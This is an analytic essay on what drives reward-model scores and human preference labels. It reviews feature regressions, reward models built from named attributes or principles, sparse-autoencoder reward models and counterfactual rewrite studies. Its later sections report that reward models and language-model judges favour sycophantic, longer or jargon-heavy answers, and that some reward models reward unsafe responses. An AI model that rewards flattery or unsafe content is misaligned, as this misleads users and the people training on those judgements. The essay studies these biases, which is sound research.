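Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67 percent of the reward model's improvement over chance. This is the average of the five shares in the last column, which counts every dataset equally. Dividing the features' average gain over chance (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) gives about 65 percent. This figure is lower because it gives more weight to datasets where the reward model gains a lot, and the largest gains are on Reddit and HH-RLHF, where the features do worst.

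The shares range from 30 to 93 percent across datasets, so neither figure is a good guide to any one of them. On LMArena, a few features predict votes nearly as well as the reward model does, although the reward model doesn't predict them very well. On HH-RLHF, the features miss most of what the reward model has learned.

The column for the full embeddings helps show where predictive power is lost. On average the features keep 84 percent of the embeddings' gain over chance, so reducing 1,536 numbers to a handful loses fairly little. On HH-RLHF, though, a regression on all 1,536 numbers achieves only about half of the reward model's gain. The sparse autoencoder didn't cause that shortfall. Either the embeddings lack the missing information, or they contain it in a form that a simple regression can't use. Some of it probably concerns how well a response fits its prompt, because these embeddings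 cover only the responses. When Movva and colleagues added terms for the interaction between prompt and response, the AUC of the embeddings on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

This may also be why Sharma and colleagues' ratings did so well on part of the same dataset. When GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, it could draw on the conversation and its own knowledge. Features that rich can predict more, but they are less simple as drivers. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different measures (accuracy and AUC) and different selections of pairs.

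Movva and colleagues have some evidence that their features correspond to people's reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they preferred a response, and the method never used those explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. The active features match much more often than chance, but a third of the explanations are general enough to match features picked at random.

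### Adding named features to a reward model

Another way to test a named feature is to give it to a reward model as an extra input. If the predictions improve, the model wasn't already making full use of that feature. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) did this on HH-RLHF with four features: length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. Adding all four raised the AUC of the best of its ten models from 0.74 to 0.84. On its own, toxicity raised it to 0.80, similarity to 0.79, length to 0.77, and refusal to 0.76.

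These gains are surprisingly large given how little the features differ between preferred and rejected responses in the same data. Preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The refusal indicator is positive for 72 to 73 percent of both, and the similarity scores are almost identical. The features may matter in combination, as Oprea and Bâra suggest, but they report no test of any particular combination. A refusal rate above 70 percent also looks too high for this dataset, so the indicator probably flags many responses that aren't refusals. The text-only baseline of 0.74 may have been weak, since Movva and colleagues' reward model reached 0.789 from the text alone on a filtered version of HH-RLHF. The study is therefore only weak evidence that reward models overlook length or refusal.

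### The drivers change with the dataset

A few preferences turn up almost everywhere. People tend to choose direct answers that stay on topic, and they prefer headings and lists to plain paragraphs. On Community Alignment, directness raises the win rate by 36 points, and writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of the annotators there prefer paragraphs.

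Most other drivers depend on the dataset. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect there. In most of the pairs where this feature is strongest, one chatbot correctly refuses a toxic request and the other gives an unsafe answer, which voters overwhelmingly choose. On HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points.

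Each dataset has its own sparse autoencoder, which makes features hard to compare across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same list of features. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms raised it on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment. Developers often mix such datasets when they train a reward model, so whether the model approves of jokes may depend on the mixture.

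How the responses are generated also matters, because it determines which features vary within a pair. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 language models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether they answer at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four responses with "diverse values", and these differ more in subject matter. A regression on PRISM could easily miss a preference that shows up clearly on Community Alignment, even if both groups of annotators shared it.

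### When a feature stands in for something else

In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. That probably explains the penalty better than a dislike of environmentalism, since 75 percent of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

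Suppose someone asks what to give a nephew for his birthday, and one response spends half its length on recycled packaging. People may reject it because it doesn't help them choose a present, in which case they would also have rejected a digression about football. The driver is then irrelevance, and sustainability predicts rejection only because irrelevant passages in this dataset are often about that topic.

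The method is prone to this kind of substitution because it derives features from the responses alone, while relevance depends on both the response and its prompt. Irrelevance can therefore appear only indirectly, for instance as a topic that is often out of place. Asking a model for responses with diverse values probably makes such topics more common.

Irrelevance may not explain the whole effect. The size of the effect varied with the annotators' politics and country, which suggests that some of them were reacting to the topic itself. If an analysis of only the prompts that ask about sustainability found no penalty, irrelevance would be the better explanation. The difference matters because a reward model that learned to penalise the topic would give low scores to good answers about solar panels.

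### When no simple pattern predicts the winner

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search for even simpler features. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. Each pattern is a line of code that returns true or false. The researchers then test whether each pattern is associated with a label, correct for the number of tests, and repeat the test on data they had set aside. Because the patterns are code, anyone can apply them to a new response and get the same answer, which isn't true of a description like "emphasises sustainability".

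They tried this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models that labels some responses as chosen and others as rejected. In the Focus part of the benchmark, the odds of being rejected are 6.4 times as high for responses of more than 300 words as for shorter ones. In the Safety part, when a prompt requests personal information, the odds of being chosen are 161 times as high for responses with a refusal phrase as for those without one. LMArena's voters had the opposite preference. In the Factuality part, the odds of being chosen are 2.8 times as high for responses with section headings.

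The part called Ties has 195 significant patterns and Focus has 163, while Mathematics has four and Factuality has three. In Precise IF, which tests whether a response follows exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether this part has no surface signal or has one that their patterns can't express.

The choice of patterns may be the problem. Suppose one prompt asks for exactly three paragraphs and another asks for an answer without the letter "u". Having three paragraphs helps with the first prompt and is irrelevant to the second, so counting paragraphs won't predict winners across the whole set. Whether a response follows the instruction might predict them very well. That feature is easy to state, but checking it requires reading each instruction and working out what would satisfy it. The failure to find a simpler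 driver therefore applies only to the kind of patterns tested.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't run a reward model in this part of the work, so their claim that the method recovers known biases of reward models goes too far. The patterns describe the benchmark's labels, and some of them are justified, as when the safer response to a request for personal information is a refusal. In Focus, long responses mostly lose, so a reward model with the known bias towards length would do badly there.

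### From labels to scores

Most of this research also tests predictions of people's labels rather than of a reward model's scores. Movva and colleagues measure how well their features and the reward model each predict people's choices. The 67 percent compares those two predictors, so it doesn't mean that the features predict 67 percent of the reward model's approvals. Running the same regression with the reward model's preferred response in place of the person's would show how well the features predict those approvals. The result might be higher, because a reward model always gives the same text the same score, whereas people are inconsistent. It might also be lower if the reward model relies on features missing from the list.

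In one experiment, Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in up to 1,000 of them, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on the Safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent, where guessing would get 25 percent, with no measurable loss elsewhere. This explains the reward model's approvals by their origin in the training data, but it leaves open whether the model had learned to reward the absence of a refusal phrase, the unsafe content itself, or both. The two seem to be partly separate, at least in the votes, because people favoured sexual content even when the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

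The regressions also show only correlation. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that their features affect people's preferences, and that a model can learn a feature either way. A feature may also predict the labels without the trained model using it. Ravuru and Srivastava found examples of this in simpler networks that classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They found ten patterns that predicted the labels, then had a language model edit each one out of sample sentences without changing the correct answer. The edits noticeably changed the predictions of BERT, an older language model they had trained on the task, for nine of the ten patterns, but changed those of RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, for only six. Removing the pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, had no significant effect on either model, although that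 test had only 27 usable examples.

Two reward models trained on the same preference data could also differ in this way, and a regression on the labels would give the same explanation for both.

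## Can a reward model be built from named parts?

Researchers can also test a proposed explanation by building a reward model from it. They choose parts that people can name, such as accuracy and level of detail, and combine them into a score. If those parts fully account for approval, the assembled model should judge about as well as an opaque one. Smith challenged believers in a moral sense to subtract the known sources of approval and say what was left. Nobody can do that subtraction with a feeling, but researchers can at least measure the gap in accuracy between the assembled model and the opaque one.

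As with a regression, a working reward model built from named parts would show that those parts are sufficient, but not that an opaque model uses them. Failure may only mean that the researchers picked the wrong parts. The parts also have to be simpler than approval, so "quality" can't be one of them.

### Scoring stated attributes

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, have a language model rate each response from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, such as whether it is factually correct, easy to read or detailed enough. The response's length is a fourteenth feature. A logistic regression combines them:

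P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ₁ × difference in feature 1 + … + λ₁₄ × difference in feature 14)

The regression learns only the 14 weights, λ₁ to λ₁₄, from people's comparisons. The formula is much like Sharma and colleagues' regression on GPT-4's ratings, but Go and colleagues also use the fitted formula as a reward model to choose responses.

A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Claude 2, a chatbot from Anthropic, then compared that pick with a random response from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the ordinary reward model's picks won 58.8 percent of the comparisons and the assembled model's won 74.2 percent, although both models used the same 3-billion-parameter language model and the same training pairs. When GPT-3.5 did the assembled model's rating instead, its win rate rose to 81.0 percent in a single run. On a dataset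 of Reddit replies, the assembled model won 58.0 percent and the ordinary one 56.4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

The ordinary model probably had too little data. It was trained on at most 20,000 pairs, which is plenty for fitting the assembled model's 14 weights but probably not for fitting billions of parameters. A different reward model, trained on a larger collection, reached 82.9 percent on HH-RLHF. The contest may also have favoured the assembled model. Claude 2 judged the results instead of people, and it was told to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which are all among the 13 attributes.

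Helpfulness alone won 70.7 percent, about 86 percent of the full model's gain over a 50 percent win rate. This is a more serious problem for the reduction, because deciding whether a reply is better mostly consists of deciding whether it is helpful. Helpfulness is therefore hardly simpler than the approval it is supposed to explain. The ratings are also as opaque as a reward model's score.

The weights are easy to read but hard to interpret. They depend on which language model does the rating:

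| Attribute | Weight, GPT-3.5 ratings | Weight, Flan-T5 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readable | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Considers the user's context | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Both regressions used the same dataset of human choices. Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent, with a few exceptions, but the exceptions are large. The attribute with the biggest weight in one column ranks tenth of 14 in the other, and readability's weight changes from positive in the first column to negative in the second. Someone who read only the second column might conclude that people dislike readable answers, which is almost certainly wrong. The attributes mostly rise and fall together, so the regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much.

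Having few weights does have a benefit. In another experiment, Go and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the truth and trained new models to imitate its preferences. Each new model then chose from larger and larger sets of responses, up to 16 for the model that used GPT-3.5's ratings and up to 256 for the others. If a model has learned the right thing, the average true score of its choices should rise along with the average score it gives them. For the assembled models, the rank correlation between these averages was about 0.93 or higher on both datasets. For the ordinary model, it was 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on the Reddit data. So some of what an ordinary model learns beyond the named parts is probably error, at least when it has little data.

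### When the right weight depends on the prompt

Fixed weights have a limit that no choice of numbers can fix. Suppose a reward model has two attributes, helpfulness and safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A student asks how far a cannonball will fly. Response A works through the calculation, and response B gives a vague outline and avoids talking about cannons. Someone else asks how many painkillers they can take for a headache. Here response A explains the doses thoroughly but leaves out the daily maximum, and response B is brief but includes it. Suppose the attribute scores happen to be the same for both questions:

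| | Helpfulness | Safety | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

A is the better answer about the cannonball, and B is the better answer about painkillers. Each answer's attribute scores are the same for both questions, so any fixed weights must give the same winner. With equal weights that winner is A, which is wrong for the painkillers. Putting more weight on safety makes it B, but then the cannonball result is wrong. The weight on safety therefore has to depend on what the user asked.

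Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, make the same point about prompts that invite unsafe answers and prompts about mathematics. Their reward model, ArmoRM, lets the weights vary. They started from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and attached a layer that reads 19 scores from its internal state. The layer learned to match existing ratings for 19 objectives, including honesty, correctness, safety and code style. A second network, the *gate*, looks only at the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1:

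score = g₁(prompt) × r₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × r₁₉

Here r₁ to r₁₉ are the objective scores, corrected for length. Most of the raw scores rise with verbosity, which is itself one of the objectives, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others. They choose each multiple so that the score's correlation with verbosity disappears on a reference dataset.

On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's advantage over its base model came from difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). It was slightly worse on ordinary chat. But ArmoRM was also trained on nearly 600,000 rated examples, and its gate was trained on ten preference datasets. Wang and colleagues report no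 test that separates the effect of this extra data from that of splitting the score into objectives.

ArmoRM's score for any single prompt can be explained by listing the 19 objective scores and the weights the gate gave them. The weights themselves are harder to explain. The gate is a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, and its design doesn't show why a question about painkillers should raise the weight on safety. The gate also complicates analysis with *reward-lens*, which averages the 19 objectives' directions for overall analyses but doesn't try to incorporate the gate into a single direction, because the relevant direction changes with every prompt.

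So the learned weighting moves part of what needs explaining into the gate, but not all of it. The gate doesn't take the response as input, so it can't reward a phrase or a format directly. And because no weight is negative, a response that beats its rival on all 19 corrected scores wins whatever the weights are. The gate can change which response wins only when each scores higher on some objectives. With 19 objectives that may be most of the time, but Wang and colleagues don't report how well ArmoRM does with fixed weights, which would show how much depends on the gate. The gate might also have a predictive reduction of its own, if a few features of the prompt, such as whether it asks for medical advice, predicted the weights well.

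The 19 scores are harder to defend as simple parts. Two of them predict ratings of overall quality, so they come close to restating the approval. The rest have more specific names, but ArmoRM computes all 19 from the internal state of a reward model that had already learned which responses people prefer. Its "honesty" score could draw on anything in that state that helps predict honesty ratings, including general approval.

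### Principles in plain language

Researchers can have a language model propose the parts instead of choosing them themselves. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model applies it to give feedback during training. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) do the reverse, starting with the choices and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce them.

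A language model first reads each preference pair with its label and suggests principles that could explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite response. Many suggestions are near-duplicates, so the method groups similar ones and keeps one at random from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to every training pair and votes for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant. The method discards principles that don't help predict the labels and those relevant to less than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top few become the constitution. To test it, a language model reads the constitution and labels new pairs.

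A good result on ordinary data would prove little, because a language model can predict many human choices without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons. GPT-4o, judging by its usual standards, agreed with 27 percent of the reversed labels. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66 percent. In a larger run, with 324 training pairs, the figures were 34 and 61 percent. The principles clearly contained information about the labels. But reversing each of GPT-4o's usual choices would have matched more of them, about 73 percent in the first run and 66 percent in the second, so the constitutions missed some of what "pick the worse answer" could express. GPT-3.5, given the same constitutions as GPT-4o in the smaller run, did no better than chance.

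The constitution also lacks a way to weigh its principles against each other, which ArmoRM's gate supplies. For example, "prefer the more concise response" and "prefer the more complete response" often conflict, and a list containing both doesn't settle which should win. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles isn't a decision rule until it has an *executor*, something that turns the principles into a verdict. The executor is usually a language model, which can settle conflicts or fill gaps with preferences of its own.

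Clifford and colleagues tested how much the executor contributes by keeping the principles the same and comparing a language model with a simple majority vote, in which each relevant principle counts once. They averaged the results over three datasets and six choices of language model. The language model reproduced 64.5 percent of people's choices on new pairs, and the majority vote reproduced 60.7 percent. Given the same principles, the two executors agreed with each other on only 73.4 percent of pairs.

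Better principles narrowed the gap. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak candidate principles early and had a language model rewrite the middling ones based on where they succeeded and failed. The majority vote then reached 64.6 percent and the language model 65.5 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for readable explanations, because anyone can check a majority vote once the individual votes are known. It also suggests that the language model's earlier lead came partly from compensating for bad principles. But the two methods still disagreed on about a fifth of the pairs, and 65 percent accuracy leaves many choices unexplained, whether because the principles miss something or because people are inconsistent.

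The other difficulties concern the principles themselves. A principle can be accurate and often relevant yet add nothing, because another principle already covers the same cases. After the rewriting, the typical principle looked considerably better on its own, but the language model's overall accuracy rose by only one point. Different language models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both marked one of the original principles as relevant to a pair, they chose the same response about 72 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent when one model was asked twice. Some of the disagreement is therefore noise, but not all of it, so a principle's wording alone doesn't determine what it means.

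Neither study shows that a constitution can replace a well-trained reward model. Findeis and colleagues found that a reward model fine-tuned on few training pairs did worse than their method, but they acknowledge that one trained on extensive data might do better.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric handles the weighting problem differently, by using separate criteria for each prompt. For the question about painkillers, it might award points for stating the daily maximum and for warning that other medicines can contain the same drug. The rubric for the cannonball would have different criteria, and neither rubric would need a general rule about how much safety counts. A language model checks the response against each criterion, as in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, and the reward can be a weighted sum of the results.

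This makes a single score easy to explain. The response lost two points because it didn't give the daily maximum, which anyone can check. The explanation doesn't extend to other prompts because they have other criteria. The rubric's author chooses what matters for this question, which is the gate's role in ArmoRM. One can ask a pharmacist who wrote the rubric to explain those choices, but if a language model wrote it, the judgement about what makes a good answer is again inside a network.

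The language model that applies the rubric can also affect the score. Clifford and colleagues expect their findings about constitutions to carry over to rubrics, since in both cases the result depends on the model that reads the criteria. But they tested general principles, and a criterion like "states the daily maximum" probably leaves less room for disagreement than "is more balanced". Some evidence also suggests that a total score can be steadier than its parts. When Go and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword the descriptions of all 13 attributes, the assembled model's win rate went from 74.2 to 71.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error. A stable total is useful for training a chatbot, but it would be more useful as an explanation if the scores on the individual criteria were equally stable.

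### Parts found first and named afterwards

Attributes, principles and rubric criteria all start out as words, but one can also find the parts mathematically and then try to name them. Luo and colleagues (2025) do this with *principal-component analysis*, a standard way of summarising data with many dimensions. For each preference pair, one can subtract the internal state for the rejected response from the state for the chosen one. The analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a small reward head with its own score, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the reward.

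These parts don't overlap in the way Go and colleagues' attributes do, because the method makes them uncorrelated in the data it analyses. But the parts are based on how the data varies, without regard to meaning. The first direction might combine length, formality and whether the response contains code because those tend to vary together in the dataset, and a name for it, such as "thoroughness", would be only a guess.

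*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses a related method to represent people who disagree. It learns a small set of reward functions shared by everyone and a list of weights for each person, so a new person's reward model requires only a few new weights. Freedman acknowledges that the shared functions are "not inherently interpretable". This is to be expected, because the same rewards can be built from different sets of functions. Suppose a person's reward is 2f + g, where f and g are two shared functions. If we replace f and g with their sum, s = f + g, and their difference, d = f − g, the same reward becomes 1.5s + 0.5d. Everyone's scores can be rewritten this way without changing any prediction, so if weights may take any value, we can't tell from people's choices whether f and g or s and d are the real parts.

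Principal-component analysis avoids this ambiguity by requiring each part to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible and to be at right angles to the others, but these rules are a convention. If a model with a handful of such parts judges well, then preferences vary in only a few ways. That is a real discovery, but it isn't a reduction to named drivers until someone can identify each part in a new response without consulting the model.

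### A signed weight for every feature

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, also find the parts first, but they use many thousands of them. Their reward model, SARM, has a sparse autoencoder built in, so that the reward head works only with its features:

score = z₁ × w₁ + z₂ × w₂ + …

Each z measures how strongly a feature is active at the end of the response, and each w is that feature's learned weight. An active feature raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. Unlike an explanation fitted to a finished reward model, the formula accounts for the score exactly.

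To build SARM, Zhang and colleagues first trained the sparse autoencoder on internal states from the middle layer of a language model as it read ordinary web text. They used only the states at the ends of sentences, hoping to capture what a sentence is about instead of its individual words. They then removed the upper half of the language model, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and used about 80,000 preference pairs to train the lower half and the weights. The largest version has about 65,000 features, up to 192 of which can be active at once.

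That version of SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. An ordinary reward model with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. SARM's readable last step therefore doesn't obviously lower its score. However, more than two thirds of its lead comes from Ties, one of the benchmark's six parts, and it does worse than the ordinary model on Factuality and Safety. Zhang and colleagues took the other models' scores from a public leaderboard, so differences in training could account for the gap. Two smaller versions of SARM scored 62.5 and 64.2.

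They also replaced the trained features with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4, so the trained features evidently help. But the model without them still did better than ArmoRM, which shows that the lower half of the network can do much of the judging by itself. That half continued to learn after the autoencoder was frozen, so it could learn to predict which response people would prefer and express that prediction through whichever features were available. The feature "ethical considerations" might then be active partly because the network had already judged the response to be good.

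It therefore matters whether the names fit. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read texts that activated each feature and describe what they had in common. Feature 60427, which they call "ethical considerations", has a weight of +0.000706. One of its example texts warns against asking for sensitive information by email, and another proposes a conversation about equality and respect. A third only invites the user to ask further questions, which has nothing to do with ethics. Chatbots typically end replies with such an invitation or by suggesting another topic, as the second text does, so the feature may respond in part to polite endings.

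Feature 13950, "derogatory and offensive", has a weight of −0.000828. Its examples include a joke that insults several nationalities and a flippant remark about the listener's death. The remaining example advises someone to live frugally, move often and use false names to avoid attention, which may help a criminal but isn't derogatory. GPT-4o's longer description also covers illegal content, so the short name is too narrow. Both weights are small, but a feature's contribution also depends on how active it is.

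Three examples per feature can't settle how good the names are in general. The procedure is also a weaker check than the one Movva and colleagues used, in which a second language model had to use each description to sort new pairs. An earlier, longer version of the paper, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), also titled *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, includes the instructions to GPT-4o, which were to explain the pattern and rate its consistency from 1 to 5 in the same answer. It is easy to find a pattern in a few texts after seeing them. That version also includes a warning that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

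Zhang and colleagues offer one experiment as evidence that the features give control over the score. They found the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the benchmark again. The preferred responses to safety prompts received higher scores, while the scores of all other responses, including the rejected answers to the same prompts, barely changed. Because the score is a sum, changing a weight necessarily changes the score wherever the feature is active. So the informative result is that the feature was active mainly on the responses it was meant to pick out. The experiment doesn't show whether a considered refusal, just an apologetic opening, or something else in those responses activates the feature. Testing this would require editing the responses while keeping the weights fixed.

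## Does changing one feature of a response change its score?

Since prediction alone can't show that a feature affects the score, researchers also make counterfactual rewrites and score those. If each rewrite changes only the feature under study, averaging over many responses gives that feature's causal effect:

effect = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

In practice a language model usually does the rewriting, and it often changes more than the instructions ask for.

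### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when they told it to change nothing except the feature under study. To see how much this matters, they planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. They then estimated how beginning with a vowel affects the scores of FsfairX, an open reward model. The true effect should be about zero. Here is what happened to one review:

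| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite, beginning with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points. Reber and colleagues instead compare the rewrite with a second rewrite made from it. GPT-4o has fixed the typos in both, so they don't affect the comparison, and the estimated effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

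The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that GPT-4o's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so it is as likely to fix typos when making a review cheerful as when making it gloomy. The other is that these changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the feature.

Some rewrites break the first assumption. One answer introduces a list of what a criminal justice degree is able to do for students. To make the answer negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive wording, and the score rose to 0.109. Under the double-rewrite method, the whole difference between the two rewrites' scores counts as the effect of sentiment. But the negative version is probably also false, so the second rewrite probably changed the answer's accuracy as well as its sentiment.

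The correction matters for the well-known claim that reward models favour length. In one example, GPT-4o lengthened an answer about solid-state drives, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.1339 to 0.1735. But GPT-4o had also changed "ssd's" to "SSDs", and when it shortened the new version, the score fell only to 0.1633. The estimated effect of length is about 0.040 when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but about 0.010 when the two rewrites are compared. Across several leading reward models, the double-rewrite estimates for length were much smaller than the plain differences in average score between longer and shorter responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages.

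That is probably too strong as a general conclusion. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. It also found biases related to the styles of particular language models and to the order of answers.

### Edits that reverse a preference

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) study why a reward model preferred one particular response to another, which an average effect doesn't explain. They look for edits that reverse the preference, using 15 attributes that include harmlessness, helpfulness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and then edits around them, making the preferred response worse or the other one better.

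In their illustration, a user asks how to pass a chemistry exam. One response suggests revising bonding types and practising with a friend, and the other vaguely suggests reading a book. The reward model prefers the first. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" makes the first response less helpful and lowers its score, but the model still prefers it. Replacing "practise with" with "copy from" makes it encourage cheating, and the model then prefers the second response. An attribute's *preference flip rate* is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the model's preference.

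A flip rate is easy to understand, but it depends on both the strength of the driver and how close the two responses' scores were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point reverses the preference if the gap was 0.5, but not if it was 1.5. Jiang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to make the edited response better or worse than its rival overall, not only on the chosen attribute. A flip may therefore reflect a change in overall quality, and they don't use a second rewrite to correct for this.

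The method can still show that the same preference in two reward models depends on different attributes. Jiang and colleagues compared two small reward models with the same architecture but different training data. Both preferred a response that avoided giving out private information about a phone number. For one model, edits to any of five attributes reversed the preference, including appropriateness and assertiveness, which mostly concern manner. For the other, which was trained partly on comparisons about harmlessness, only edits to informativeness or to "sensitivity", which is about personal information, changed the preference. Some edits also had odd effects. Adding "the hell" to a response about betting on dog fights raised its score from the second model and from a stronger one with 8 billion parameters.

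The effect of an edit also depends on which response is changed. Jiang and colleagues ranked the attributes by how often making the preferred response worse on each one reversed the preference, and then by how often making the other response better did. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. So even if removing a feature from the preferred response reverses the preference, adding that feature to the other response may not.

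### Where reward models and people disagree

If people prefer answers with lists, a reward model that favours lists is doing what its developers wanted, so a feature's effect on the score isn't necessarily a fault. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore gave the same edited pairs to reward models and to people. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

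For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions and used the double rewrite from *RATE*. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites formed the pair. The questions about length, structure and jargon came from LMArena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they mostly used questions that people had written about language-processing research.

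Each pair was decided by a majority of three people. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions often required expertise. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs.

| Feature | How often reward models chose the version with more of it | How often people did |
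|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

The reward models' preference for length is fairly mild, which fits the smaller effects in *RATE*. They differ from people on length because people usually preferred the shorter version. The reward models were close to neutral on jargon, while people disliked it. The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges had a different problem, choosing the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

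Reward models and people can favor a feature at similar rates and still disagree about individual pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 12.6 percent of the structure pairs, 40.6 percent of the sycophancy pairs, and more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. The average over all five features was 39.4 percent. Two judges who each independently chose the sycophantic version half the time would disagree on 50 percent of pairs, so the reward models were only a little better than chance at predicting when people would prefer that version. On jargon, two judges choosing independently at the rates in the table would disagree on about 49 percent of pairs, and the reward models did no better.

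Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human judgements. The published agreement rates, which leave out ties and three-way splits, imply that all three people agreed on only about 16 percent of the length pairs and 22 percent of the sycophancy pairs. With so many two-to-one votes, three other people might often have produced a different majority. The gap between 60.1 and 33.7 percent for length is more reliable than the majority on any single pair because it averages over many pairs. All three judges agreed on about 57 percent of the vagueness pairs, but those judges were the researchers and knew what the study was about.

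At least one rewrite also changed more than the intended feature. To lengthen a sentence on the benefits of exercise, it added advice about jogging for 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, which also gave the sentence more information and jargon. The published instruction for removing structure repeats the one for removing flattery. This may only be a copying error, but it makes the structure result harder to check.

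Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one response was structured, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. These pairs therefore gave a reward model little evidence that people dislike jargon.

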